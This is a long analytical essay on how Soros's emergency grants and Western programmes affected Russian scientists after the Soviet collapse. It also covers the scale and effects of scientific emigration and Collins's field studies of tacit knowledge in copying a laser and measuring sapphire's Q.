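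The figure for staying in science is much less certain than the one for papers. At the eligibility line, 55.4% of the eligible scientists published something in 1998–2002, compared with 49.5% of the ineligible. Dividing that six-point gap by 0.15 gives an estimated grant effect of 40 points. With groups of 543 and 386 people, a gap that size would appear by chance about one time in thirteen. The larger regression makes chance a less likely explanation, but the division also magnifies the effect of any other difference between the groups. For example, the share of scientists from Russia was seven points higher in the eligible group. If that alone had kept two more people in a hundred publishing, it would have added 13 or 14 points to the estimated effect of a grant.

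Ganguli also defines "staying in science" narrowly, as publishing at least one article that the database covers. Someone who taught students and kept an instrument running for five years but published only in a local journal counts as having left.

The timing is odd too. A payment worth one year's salary should have kept people in science mostly at the start, but the estimated effect on staying is small in 1994–97 and large afterwards. Part of the reason may be that papers are published after a delay, so some people who had already left science still appear to be in it. The money may also have supported people until they could find other funding. Ganguli also suggests an "anointment effect", in which winning a foreign grant raised a scientist's reputation or confidence.

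Interviews give that last idea some support. *The Advent of Grants* (Ilin and Belik, 2020) draws on oral histories from Russian academics, some of whom remembered their first grant applications in the 1990s as an important part of who they were. They described themselves as ambitious and independent, the virtues the new system rewarded. But the interviews probably missed people who won a grant and left research anyway, and the memories were more than twenty years old.

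The grants appear to have added 41 citations to papers from 1994–97, on a baseline of five. That seems implausibly large for a $500 grant, and a handful of much-cited articles could account for all of it. The number of papers is less easily skewed by such outliers. The gain in papers peaked in 1999–2000 and was no longer distinguishable from zero by 2005–06.

### A hundred dollars a paper

Ganguli calculates that the 141 grant recipients right at the cutoff each produced 4.84 extra papers. That makes 683 extra papers for $70,500, or about $103 each. The cost is so low partly because it leaves out nearly everything else research needs. The institute still supplied the building, the library and whatever equipment worked, and the state had already paid for the scientist's training.

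The estimate of 4.84 extra papers applies only to scientists near the cutoff whose grant depended on the rule, so it can't be multiplied by all 28,000 recipients to give a total of over 135,000. A scientist with 15 recent papers and colleagues in Germany might have carried on without a grant, or might have left even with one. Still, the cutoff was not at the bottom of the profession, since the median scientist in Ganguli's wider sample had four qualifying papers, only one more than the rule required.

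The sample includes only scientists who had published in the leading Soviet journals and had a paper with a former Soviet address in 1992 or 1993. It therefore misses those who had stopped publishing by then, which matters because a grant in early 1992 might have kept some of them publishing. Ganguli also dropped very common surnames such as Ivanov, because there was no way to tell which Ivanov wrote which paper. That matters less and probably does no harm, since nothing suggests that people with common surnames responded differently to money.

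### Why Moscow was different

Ganguli's explanation of how the grants worked starts from a scientist's outside option, the best job they could take if they left their present research. A scientist stays if the pay, the working conditions and the pleasure of doing research together outweigh what that job offers. The grant raised the pay for research for a year. Whether that was enough to keep a scientist depended on how good the other job was.

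As an invented example, a chemist in a provincial city earns $20 a month at an institute and could earn $40 driving a lorry. A $500 grant spread over a year adds about $42 a month, which makes the institute the better-paid choice. A chemist in Moscow with the same salary and grant would have about $62 a month, far less than the $150 offered by a trading company. The cost of living was also higher in Moscow, and scientists there were more likely to find other grants, so each dollar from Soros mattered less.

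The estimates fit this account. Outside Moscow, a grant raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1994–97 by 38 percentage points. In Moscow, Ganguli found no significant effect on staying in research. The gain in papers over the first four years was nearly the same in both places, at 2.0 outside Moscow and 1.7 in the city. The grant seems to have achieved this outside Moscow mainly by keeping people in research who would otherwise have stopped, and in Moscow by increasing the output of those who were staying anyway.

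This pattern is plausible but not proven. The estimates for the two groups are imprecise, and when Ganguli tested whether eligibility had a different effect in Moscow, using the 929 scientists at the eligibility cutoff, the difference was not statistically significant. Outside options also depended on more than location, since a young programmer in a provincial city could have had better offers than an elderly botanist in Moscow. Even so, similar studies in rich countries, where rejected applicants can usually find other money, tend to find that grants have small effects. The same reasoning would apply to any emergency scheme for AI safety researchers, who have well-paid alternatives.

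Emigration was the only outcome on which the grants had a clear effect in Moscow but none elsewhere. Ganguli had expected that the grants could either raise or lower it, since $500 could pay for a visa and a plane ticket or for a year's groceries. Among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, a grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points. Moscow had the embassies and the main international airport, so leaving was cheaper there and more people could change their minds about it. For them, the money seems to have removed the need to go abroad to support themselves.

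But the size of the effect is hard to accept. Across the whole sample, only 10% of the scientists who just missed the cutoff and kept publishing later did so from a foreign address. Either the people whose grant depended on the rule were far more likely to leave than their colleagues, or the estimated fall of 32 points is too large. A simple comparison at the cutoff shows almost no difference, with 10.0% emigrating among those who just missed it and 9.3% among those who just qualified.

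Ganguli also had no emigration records and counted a scientist as an emigrant if a paper published after 1993 gave a foreign address. This measure includes scientists who spent a year abroad and came home, but misses those who left for good and found work outside research. Dezhina and Graham report that only 20–40% of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993 stayed in science after they arrived. The finding therefore applies to scientists who continued doing research abroad and leaves out most of the people who left at the peak.

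### Money for the team

The $1,000 team grants call for a different method because too few scientists in each field scored near the cutoff, and the foundation's own scores no longer exist. Ganguli recalculated the scores and matched each of 1,027 winning team leaders with a scientist in the same field who had a similar publication record and a slightly lower score. Both had received the $500, so the comparison measures the effect of the extra team money.

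Leaders with team grants published 8–9% more after 1993 than matched non-winners. They were no more likely to stay in science, since about 85% of both groups were still publishing in 1994–97. But they were more likely to emigrate. Among those who kept publishing, 21.2% of winners later gave a foreign address, compared with 15.5% of non-winners.

The surviving records don't name the leaders' team members, so to find out how the money helped the leaders, Ganguli looked at 456 junior co-authors, people whose only article before the grants came out in 1992 or 1993. Those who had worked with a grant winner were 12 percentage points more likely to be publishing in 1994–97, but by 1998–2002 the difference had disappeared. The money appears to have kept some young people in research for a few years, which made the leaders more productive, and a few more good papers then seem to have helped the leaders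 get jobs abroad.

That account is not established. The foundation chose the winners for their stronger records. Their scores were 13% higher than those of their matches, and other scientists had cited their earlier work 12% more often. A foreign university choosing whom to hire would look at the same records, so the winners might have emigrated more often even without the $1,000. The extra papers are better evidence because Ganguli compared each scientist's output with his or her own earlier output, but that result also falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

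If the team grants did increase emigration, opinions may differ on whether they failed. Soros had set out to reverse the brain drain, and a leader's departure hurt a laboratory in Novosibirsk, probably seriously if the junior colleagues then left too. But the leader was still doing research, unlike many of the physicists who went into business.

### After the emergency

The foundation followed the emergency payments with the larger grants Soros had first had in mind. The Scientist's *Societies Aid In Large Scale Effort To Support Russian Science* describes a competition that drew 11,000 proposals, of which 9,000 met the minimum requirements. The foundation planned to spend $45–50 million on about 900 of those 9,000, or one in ten. That averages over $50,000 a project, about a hundred times the $500 emergency grant. The larger grants could buy equipment and materials, which $500 could not,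 but they reached far fewer people and took much longer to award.

A little over three years after founding the International Science Foundation, Soros cut back its work, explaining that it had always been a stop-gap for Soviet science until other donors offered more permanent support. According to Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*, the foundation's main worry was that they hadn't done so. Its programmes ended in 1997, by which time Soros had reportedly spent over $250 million. The Russian government did not begin to pay the Academy what it had promised until two years later.

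A stop-gap works only if more support follows, and the foundation couldn't control whether it did. Still, the effect on papers lasted for years after the $500 was spent. Small payments at the worst moment may therefore do some lasting good even when larger support arrives late, though Ganguli's data can't separate the effect of the first payment from that of any later grants it helped people win.

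### Would they have worked for Iran?

Western governments also paid Soviet scientists to keep weapons experts from selling their knowledge. For years, nobody tested whether this worked. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber wrote in the PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective. In 2002–03 they surveyed over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been refused, and 38% had never applied.

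*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 25% for those without a Western grant and 12% for those with one. These numbers don't quite fit together, since two equal groups would average 18.5%, so they may be based on different sets of respondents. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to move than those with only Russian ones. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

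Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, similarly judged the programmes a success overall, but stressed that one scientist in five was still open to moving to a country like North Korea. Their evidence for success is weaker than Ganguli's because Western donors chose whom to fund and scientists chose whether to apply. Scientists who already had friends in Germany or the United States were probably more likely to get a Western grant, and less interested in moving to North Korea even without one.

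Scientists whose grant applications were rejected would make a better comparison, because they had also wanted Western grants. But there were only about 70 of them, and the 25% figure combines them with people who had never applied. Respondents may also not have answered candidly. The International Science and Technology Center, which ran some of the aid programmes, paid for the survey, and scientists living partly on Western grants had an obvious reason not to say they were interested in working for Iran.

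The survey also missed the people governments worried about most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so Ball and Gerber could study only scientists elsewhere whose fields might be relevant to weapons. Those who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to move than the rest. Scientists in or near Moscow were less willing than others, perhaps because they had better alternatives at home or knew more about what such a move would involve.

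## Scientists who emigrated: numbers, careers and effects on host countries

Most scientists who left Russia for good went to richer countries, although Western governments had feared they would go to Iran. Shiltsev estimates that over 40% settled in Europe and about 30% in the United States, with smaller groups in Israel, Japan and other former Soviet republics. Permanent emigrants numbered 15,000 to 20,000, or 5% of all researchers. About half of all researchers left science, and about 45% stayed active, often with the help of foreign grants or short contracts abroad.

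These percentages and headcounts are hard to reconcile. If 15,000 to 20,000 emigrants were 5% of the total, Russia had 300,000 to 400,000 researchers. But the Soviet Union had about 1.7 million in 1990, and Russia, which received three-quarters of the research money, probably had over a million of them. In that case, under 2% emigrated, and the ratio of people leaving science to people emigrating was nearer thirty to one. Shiltsev may have meant the smaller workforce of later years, or only people doing publishable research. Either way, ten to one is a cautious estimate.

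It is also hard to say who counts as an emigrant. Shiltsev estimates that there were about three temporary visits for each permanent move, and a visit often turned into a fellowship and then a job. Ganguli (2012) writes in *Immigration & Ideas* that estimates of how many scientists left vary so widely that they are "almost meaningless".

Emigration affected some fields more than the overall share suggests. About 40% of the emigrants worked in physics or related fields, and the 2,000 to 3,000 particle and nuclear physicists among them made up 5–7% of the world's researchers in those subjects. Shiltsev estimates that the Russian wave included far more scientists than the 3,000 or more whom Nazi policies drove out of central Europe, but fewer than the 25,000 or more who moved from Britain and Canada to the United States between the 1960s and the 1980s.

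### Checking the numbers against publications

Publication records provide a partly independent check on these estimates. In *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, Subbotin and Aref (2020) used Scopus, a large database of academic publications, to follow about 659,000 authors who had given a Russian address between 1996 and 2020. They recorded a move when the country listed most often on an author's papers changed from one year to another. Someone who published from Russia in 2012 and from the United States in 2015 counted as an emigrant.

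By this method, 2.3% of the authors emigrated, or about 15,000 people. That matches Shiltsev's lower figure, but he cites this study as a source. The method could not detect moves by the half of authors who had published only one paper. Of the rest who had worked mainly from Russia in at least one year, 5% emigrated.

The true number of emigrants is probably higher. The data begin in 1996, so they miss anyone who left in 1992 and never again published under a Russian address. They also miss people who emigrated and stopped publishing, and Dezhina and Graham's figures suggest that most of those who left in 1992 and 1993 did not stay in science. But the 15,000 also include people who began their careers long after the Soviet collapse. Even with these corrections, the number of emigrants would be far smaller than the number of people who left science.

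Researchers also moved to Russia. In 2000, the worst year in the series, 21.4 of every 1,000 published researchers left and 12.7 arrived, a net loss of 8.7. The balance rose to a net gain of 1.6 in 2014, then fell to a net loss of 1.5 in 2018. The trend held when Subbotin and Aref randomly discarded 80% of their data. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on an assumption about how long researchers stayed in Russia before and after each paper.

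Even if as many researchers arrived as left, Russia could end up worse off, because the arrivals' work was cited less on average. Subbotin and Aref divided all the migrants into thirds by citations, adjusted for field and career length. Of those who moved from Russia to the United States, 45.5% were in the top third, while 48.3% of those who moved from the United States to Russia were in the bottom third.

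Emigration rose again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The president of the Academy says that many who left are now returning, but a Moscow study cited in Goble's *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion and put the loss at about 0.8% of researchers. If that is a yearly figure, it is close to the net loss of 2000. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) found losses of 1–3% at the top Moscow universities, counting only people who had already listed a new employer in their online researcher profiles. According to *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), scholars who left Russia in 2022 spread across more countries than those who left Ukraine.

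### Did the ablest leave first?

Dezhina and Graham wrote that many leading scientists took top positions abroad while thousands of others left science. Pronskikh reads Graham and Dezhina's later book as arguing that the first emigrants got the best jobs because they were disproportionately senior scientists with international reputations. Later emigrants, on this account, came more from the rank and file and did less well.

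There is good evidence that emigrants had stronger records than those who stayed. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli compared over 15,000 Russian scientists who published in leading Soviet journals just before the collapse, and found that the emigrants were younger, more often men, and among the more productive. In *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli adds that they were more likely to live in Moscow and to have had a foreign co-author. Borjas and Doran found that Soviet mathematicians who later moved to the United States had published a median of 13 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 5 for those who stayed.

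But these studies compare people who left with people who stayed. Graham and Dezhina's explanation for why early emigrants had better careers than late ones depends on the early ones having been abler, which these studies don't test. *Persecution and Migrant Self-Selection*, by Abramitzky, Baseler and Sin, provides the closest evidence, using census data from Germany, Israel and the United States. Migrants who left the Soviet bloc before or around the collapse were more educated, and did better in their new countries, than those who came later. That fits Graham and Dezhina's view, but the data cover migrants of every occupation, and the pattern may differ for scientists' chances of a professorship.

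Pronskikh argues that ability had little to do with why earlier emigrants had better careers in the United States than later ones. He compares people who arrived in about 1992–96, many of whom won professorships or ran laboratories, with people who came after 2000 and more often ended up in junior or non-academic jobs. He leaves out Nobel and Fields medallists, and thinks that competent scientists of no special fame were much the same in both periods but that the job market had changed.

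The main change, in his view, was that American universities had absorbed the special knowledge of the Soviet schools, so they no longer paid extra for it. Three other changes made things worse:

- **Visas.** The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 let scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields apply for permanent residence without a job offer. It lapsed in 1996, and Congress revived it only until 2006.
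- **Competition.** American universities awarded 2,571 doctorates to Chinese citizens in 1998 and 3,827 in 2005. Russians earned 216 and 255. Chinese and Indian graduates already knew how American hiring and grants worked, and most of them stayed.
- **Security.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government put visa applicants in about 200 scientific and technical fields through extra checks. These included the nuclear, chemical and biological sciences, where Soviet training had been most in demand.

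Pronskikh also thinks that many later arrivals got stuck in what the sociologist Izabela Wagner calls "ghetto laboratories", where a successful immigrant hires compatriots into subordinate posts. One example is the American group that formed around the Soviet radiation code. Its founder had a senior scientific post, while the people he recruited, mostly around or after 2000, were on a technical career track with less independence. He tried to promote them, but the laboratory's job categories made this difficult.

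The argument is plausible but weakly supported. As Pronskikh acknowledges, no register links emigrants to their later careers, so he combines population totals with illustrative cases. His account of the radiation-code group draws on his own years of observation at a single site. Most of the people he names, such as the mathematician Grigory Margulis at Yale and the physicist Alexei Abrikosov at Argonne National Laboratory, belong to the elite he set out to exclude.

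Pronskikh's best evidence about ordinary scientists comes from mathematics, but it gives his argument little support. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 15% of the tenured and tenure-eligible posts that American mathematics departments filled in 1991–92. Pronskikh calls most of them ordinary researchers. Yet the median Soviet mathematician who moved to the United States had published more than four times as many papers between 1978 and 1991 as the median American mathematician. Departments may have hired them for their ability, their unfamiliar methods, or both.

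Other figures also weaken his argument. He cites survey evidence that roughly 70% of early emigrants found work in universities or research organisations, while Dezhina and Graham put the share who stayed in science at 20–40%. The 1992 act at first covered at most 750 of the roughly 10,000 former Soviet scientists and engineers who entered the United States in the 1990s. Chinese and Indian graduates were already numerous in 1998, so the one-third rise in their combined number of doctorates over the next seven years was a large increase but hardly a new kind of competition.

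A fair test would match early and late arrivals by field, age and papers published before they left, and compare the posts they held ten years later. Until someone does that, both sides are plausibly partly right. The first arrivals were a strong group, and their knowledge was also new to their hosts when they came. Pronskikh concedes that the technology and biotechnology booms drew some later emigrants into industry, which is another reason to doubt that a modest academic career meant a less able scientist.

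### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Borjas and Doran studied how Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States affected American mathematicians. They identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians active before the collapse, of whom 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. To separate the effect of the arrivals from other changes around 1992, they needed to compare American mathematicians whom the arrivals affected strongly with others whom they hardly affected.

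During the two countries' long separation, Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different fields, so Americans whose fields drew many emigrants could be compared with those whose fields drew few. Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. These differences had historical roots, as Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow, while John Milnor and Raoul Bott shaped American work in topology. Hardly anyone in 1980 expected the Soviet Union to fall, so Americans did not choose their specialities with Soviet rivals in mind. When the emigrants came, an American expert in differential equations gained many new colleagues and competitors, while a statistician gained few.

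Borjas and Doran measured each American's exposure in three ways. The simplest to follow is an index of similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two sets of field shares)

In an invented example, 60% of Soviet papers are on differential equations and 40% on probability. An American who wrote half his papers on differential equations and half on statistics would differ from the Soviet pattern by 10, 40 and 50 percentage points in the three fields. Half the sum of these differences is 50 points, or 0.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.5. A score of 1 means an identical mix of fields, and 0 means no field in common.

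They then compared each mathematician's yearly output before and after 1992, allowing for career stage and for changes that affected everyone. On all three measures of similarity to Soviet research, the output of mathematicians with more Soviet-like interests fell relative to others'. One measure was the correlation between an American's fields and the Soviet ones. Going from no correlation to a perfect match reduced output by 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008. The average American published 6.8 in that time, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as about a third. A typical mathematician lost far less, because the average American supervisor of doctoral students had a correlation of only 0.09.

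Papers in the most-cited tenth also became about a fifth less common among the most exposed Americans. Those who wrote with an emigrant avoided this decline but did not produce more such papers than before. Careers suffered most among the young. Mathematicians with under ten years' experience whose research interests resembled those of the Soviets became much more likely to stop publishing. Mathematicians who first published after 1980 were also about ten percentage points more likely to move, usually to a less productive department, if their own had hired an emigrant.

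To estimate the effect on the total, Borjas and Doran predicted how many papers American mathematicians would have published from their records up to 1991:

| Papers per year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet emigrants in the United States | none | 371 |
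| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The emigrants' papers filled much of the gap, and the remaining shortfall could be due to chance. A second prediction, running to 2008, put the total 284 papers a year above what it would have been without the influx, also within the range of chance. The method is rough, since the prediction for the least exposed group was 28% too low, but neither version shows a clear increase in the total output of American mathematics.

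### Limited room for newcomers

The most likely reason is that the number of posts barely changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that awarded PhDs rose from 6,008 to 6,147. At the 82 highest-ranked departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. New American PhDs in mathematics had an unemployment rate of 12% in 1991. Harvard's mathematics chair, Arthur Jaffe, and its president, Derek Bok, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused.

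Emigrants also competed with other mathematicians for journal space. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for 26 countries and found larger losses where more emigrants had settled and where mathematicians published in the same international journals as everyone else. These two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation among the ten largest countries, though ten is a very small sample. India received only eight emigrants, yet Indian mathematicians whose research interests were similar to those of Soviet mathematicians still lost ground, which suggests that competition for journal space mattered even without competition for jobs.

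Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* (2012) that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received many Soviet emigrants. Their later review, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, found little evidence that established scientists became more productive.

A laboratory science with a growing budget might have made more use of the same influx than mathematics did. Mathematics needs little equipment, and its federal research funding fell slightly in real terms in the 1990s, so it had little scope to expand. Either way, emigration preserves a research community only if the host countries have room for it. Without new posts, scientists who get visas compete with the people already working on the same problems, and the youngest of those people are the most likely to lose out.

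### Did world science gain?

Shiltsev is more positive, writing that global science benefited from the emigrants, who became essential to large experiments at CERN, Fermilab and elsewhere. As evidence, he reports that scientists from the former Soviet Union have made up a steady 6–7% of newly elected fellows in the American Physical Society's nuclear, particle and accelerator divisions. This shows that the emigrants did well, but not that physics as a whole benefited, because the society elects a limited number of fellows. Shiltsev, who himself moved from the Budker Institute to Fermilab, does not consider who would otherwise have held these posts and honours.

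His claim and Borjas and Doran's finding can both be true, because Borjas and Doran mainly counted American output. The effect on world output also depends on what the emigrants would have done at home. Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States published about 1.3 papers a year before 1992 and 1.6 afterwards, while those who stayed went from about 0.6 to 0.4. This comparison overstates the emigrants' advantage, because Borjas and Doran could identify someone as an emigrant only if they published after 1992, whereas the group that stayed includes people who had stopped publishing. Even so, many emigrants would probably have done less mathematics, or none, had they stayed.

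Some Soviet knowledge certainly spread to the United States. In 1990 the mathematician Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, told the New York Times that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, knew a body of work on such problems that was new to Diaconis. Americans also began to cite Soviet papers more, and the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers from before the collapse was 40% higher than the earlier trend would predict.

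Emigrants were only one route for these ideas, as journals and conferences were opening at the same time. Ganguli tried to isolate the effect of emigration by tracing 809 Russian scientists who began publishing from the United States between 1992 and 2002. She compared American citations to their Soviet-era papers with American citations to similar papers by scientists who had stayed. After a scientist moved, citations to their old papers rose more than those to the matched papers. The difference was small, lasted only a few years, and was clearer in the life sciences and chemistry than in physics and mathematics. Ganguli's later brief, *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014), shows that the inflow of scientists rose sharply in the early 1990s and continued for several years.

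### Help for those who stayed

Shiltsev calls the diaspora a "bridge". Emigrants got their former colleagues access to equipment and journals, supervised students jointly, and arranged projects that brought in money and visits. A physicist at Fermilab could bring their former laboratory into an experiment, which gave its staff data to analyse when their own machines stood idle. Shiltsev thinks this help kept Russian physics going through its worst decade.

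This is believable, and the Landau Institute's emigrants, many of whom kept working with Moscow, are a good example. But Shiltsev supports the general claim with a three-page 2015 article by Dezhina and does not count the students, instruments or projects involved. It is also hard to separate the emigrants' help from other foreign money. Ganguli reports that the American government alone spent an average of $350 million a year on scientific cooperation with Russia in the 1990s, including $200 million on joint research. A Russian institute may have received some of this money because of an emigrant, or it may have been well enough connected to get it anyway.

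Emigration also seems to have harmed the training of new scientists. Ganguli's *Scientific Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation* combined publication data with official Russian statistics by region and field, and found that emigration was associated with fewer PhD admissions and graduates. The loss of supervisors could explain this, but regions and fields in deep trouble may have lost both scientists and students for the same reasons, such as low pay.

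The same contact could also train students and draw them away. Fermilab's Accelerator Physics Center, which Shiltsev directed from 2007 to 2018, ran a summer programme for physics and engineering students from the former Soviet Union. Pronskikh recalls that students from Novosibirsk State University and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology were especially well represented. Some participants later took longer jobs at the laboratory or began American doctorates. The programme was small and came long after the worst years. It ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when American institutions cut back their work with Russian universities.

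## Field studies of unwritten know-how

Students in Fermilab's summer programme probably learned things that no textbook could have taught them. Sociologists have studied such tacit knowledge by interviewing experimenters and watching them try to copy one another's work. One of their cases follows the transfer of a technique from a Moscow laboratory in 1998 and 1999, when Russian science was at its poorest.

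### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when others had reached only about half an atmosphere. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser was cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

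Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent people to work there. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for others to do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else. The builders also misjudged what mattered in their own machines, so contact with them could pass on needless requirements as well as useful tricks. One laboratory shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be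 very precise. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins admitted that his example probably suited his argument unusually well. The technique was so new that hardly anyone had learned it as a student, and tacit knowledge is easier to see in experimental work than in theory.

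### The sapphire measurements

For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had a very high quality factor, or Q, meaning that their vibrations died away very slowly. The group claimed values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to measure similar values, but until the summer of 1999 no one else had got above about 50 million. The result mattered because designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, which would add less noise to the signal.

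The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, and the time a vibration takes to fall to half its size is

0.22 × Q ÷ frequency

That is about 37 minutes at the Moscow value and under five at the best Western value. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, writes that the ringing can last for tens of years, apparently because he reads Q as a number of seconds. The shorter times fit his report that a good measurement took about 20 minutes.

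To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, and uses a laser to measure how quickly the vibration fades. The skill lies in keeping energy leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air small, because any leak makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's own.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 suspensions on it in three weeks without a reading above 20 million. When they wrote to Moscow, he looked in the notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

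Checkhov returned the next summer with another crystal, and the group worked 90 hours in a week. In mid-June 1999 they measured a Q of over 100 million, more than twice the previous Western best, though possibly only a quarter of Moscow's highest figure. They got a similar result with American sapphire, which ruled out the suspicion that Moscow had special crystals, perhaps grown for missile guidance. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

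### Thread, grease and patience

The Glasgow group had been hanging its crystals on steel piano wire. Checkhov brought very fine Chinese silk thread, which the Moscow group had chosen after trying other silks. Tungsten wire could double the Q, but only if it was polished to a degree nobody could describe, and it was harder to clamp. Checkhov therefore used silk for most runs and kept tungsten for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and draw off energy.

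The thread needed a little grease where it touched the crystal. Too little made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. The Glasgow physicists had used a laboratory grease but switched to lard after watching Checkhov. One method was to grease a thicker Italian thread, wipe it, and hang the crystal from it, which left a thin ring of fat for the fine thread to sit in. In the other, Checkhov ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The physicists copied this and found that some people's skin was too dry. Their notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease". Checkhov used lard and human grease interchangeably, although an editorial in Nature, *A little knowledge* (2014), makes the human grease sound like the missing secret.

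The group thought the most important lesson was patience. They had been inclined to accept a value if it came up several times in a morning, while Checkhov spent days changing the set-up by tiny amounts. He also halved the time they spent pumping air out of the chamber before each run, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for exploratory work. This let him make many more attempts, though a published report would probably have left it out.

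### Why Glasgow kept trying

By January 1999 the Glasgow physicists had never seen a high reading, in Moscow or at home, and the Russians had told them to expect one from the wrong crystal. They still believed the claim. Their leader told Collins that they had watched Checkhov correctly predict which changes would make the readings better or worse.

Trust of this kind can mislead, and Collins notes that a similar run of failures would nearly disprove a paranormal claim. Trust was more reasonable here because experimental mistakes usually lower the reading. Several Western universities had been less sure of the Russian work. They had few personal ties with Russian scientists and did not know how to rank Russian groups, partly because of the Cold War and partly because Russian science had since become so poor.

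Written accounts had been available for years. An English translation of the Moscow group's book, published in 1985, mentions the fatty film and gives pork fat as an example. It also has a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed the drawing was not to scale. If the group had broken up in 1992, Western physicists would still have had the book, but nobody to show them that the thread really was that short or to persuade them to keep trying.

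### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins divides the knowledge that people pass on through contact into five kinds. The last column of the table is a judgement based on his definitions.

| Kind | Why it goes unsaid | Example | Could better records capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Laser builders who answered only what visitors asked | Yes, if the holder is willing |
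| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different details, so one doesn't think to tell and the other doesn't think to ask | The short thread and the rougher vacuum | Often, if the record includes choices that seem trivial |
| Ostensive | Words can't convey it, but pointing or demonstrating can | How much grease on the crystal is enough | Partly, on film |
| Unrecognised | The holder does something important without realising it | Early laser builders who copied a short electrical lead without knowing that it mattered | Only by luck, until someone discovers that it matters |
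| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how they do it | Forming a correct sentence in one's own language | No, it needs long immersion |

He found no uncognised knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because physicists in both places already had the same broad scientific training. An institute starting with untrained people would have more to learn.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, argues that it is odd to call the short lead an example of knowledge if no one knew that its length mattered. The objection seems right about the word "knowledge", but it makes little difference to anyone trying to preserve a technique. Builders who copied a working laser got the short lead, which they might have missed if they had started from a circuit diagram.

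In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later sorted unwritten knowledge by what stops people from writing it down. Relational knowledge is what someone could describe if they made the effort. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle, and collective knowledge is what people pick up only by belonging to a community. A laboratory that expects to close in six months could save much of its relational knowledge by having people write down what they normally leave out, but it could do much less to save the other two kinds.

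Collins also suggests that published papers could easily be improved by reporting how hard an experiment was. In his invented example, a first success takes 17 months and about 165 runs, and later measurements take around seven runs. A newcomer who knew that would be less likely to give up after 20 failures.

### How a skill disappears

In both the laser and sapphire cases, people in one place still had the skill while people elsewhere struggled to learn it, so neither case shows a skill being lost. But experienced physicists who had the publications still needed a practitioner's help, which suggests that their successors would have trouble once no practitioner was left. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) apply the same reasoning to bomb designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if design stopped and no new generation learned it, the weapons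 would in a qualified sense be uninvented.

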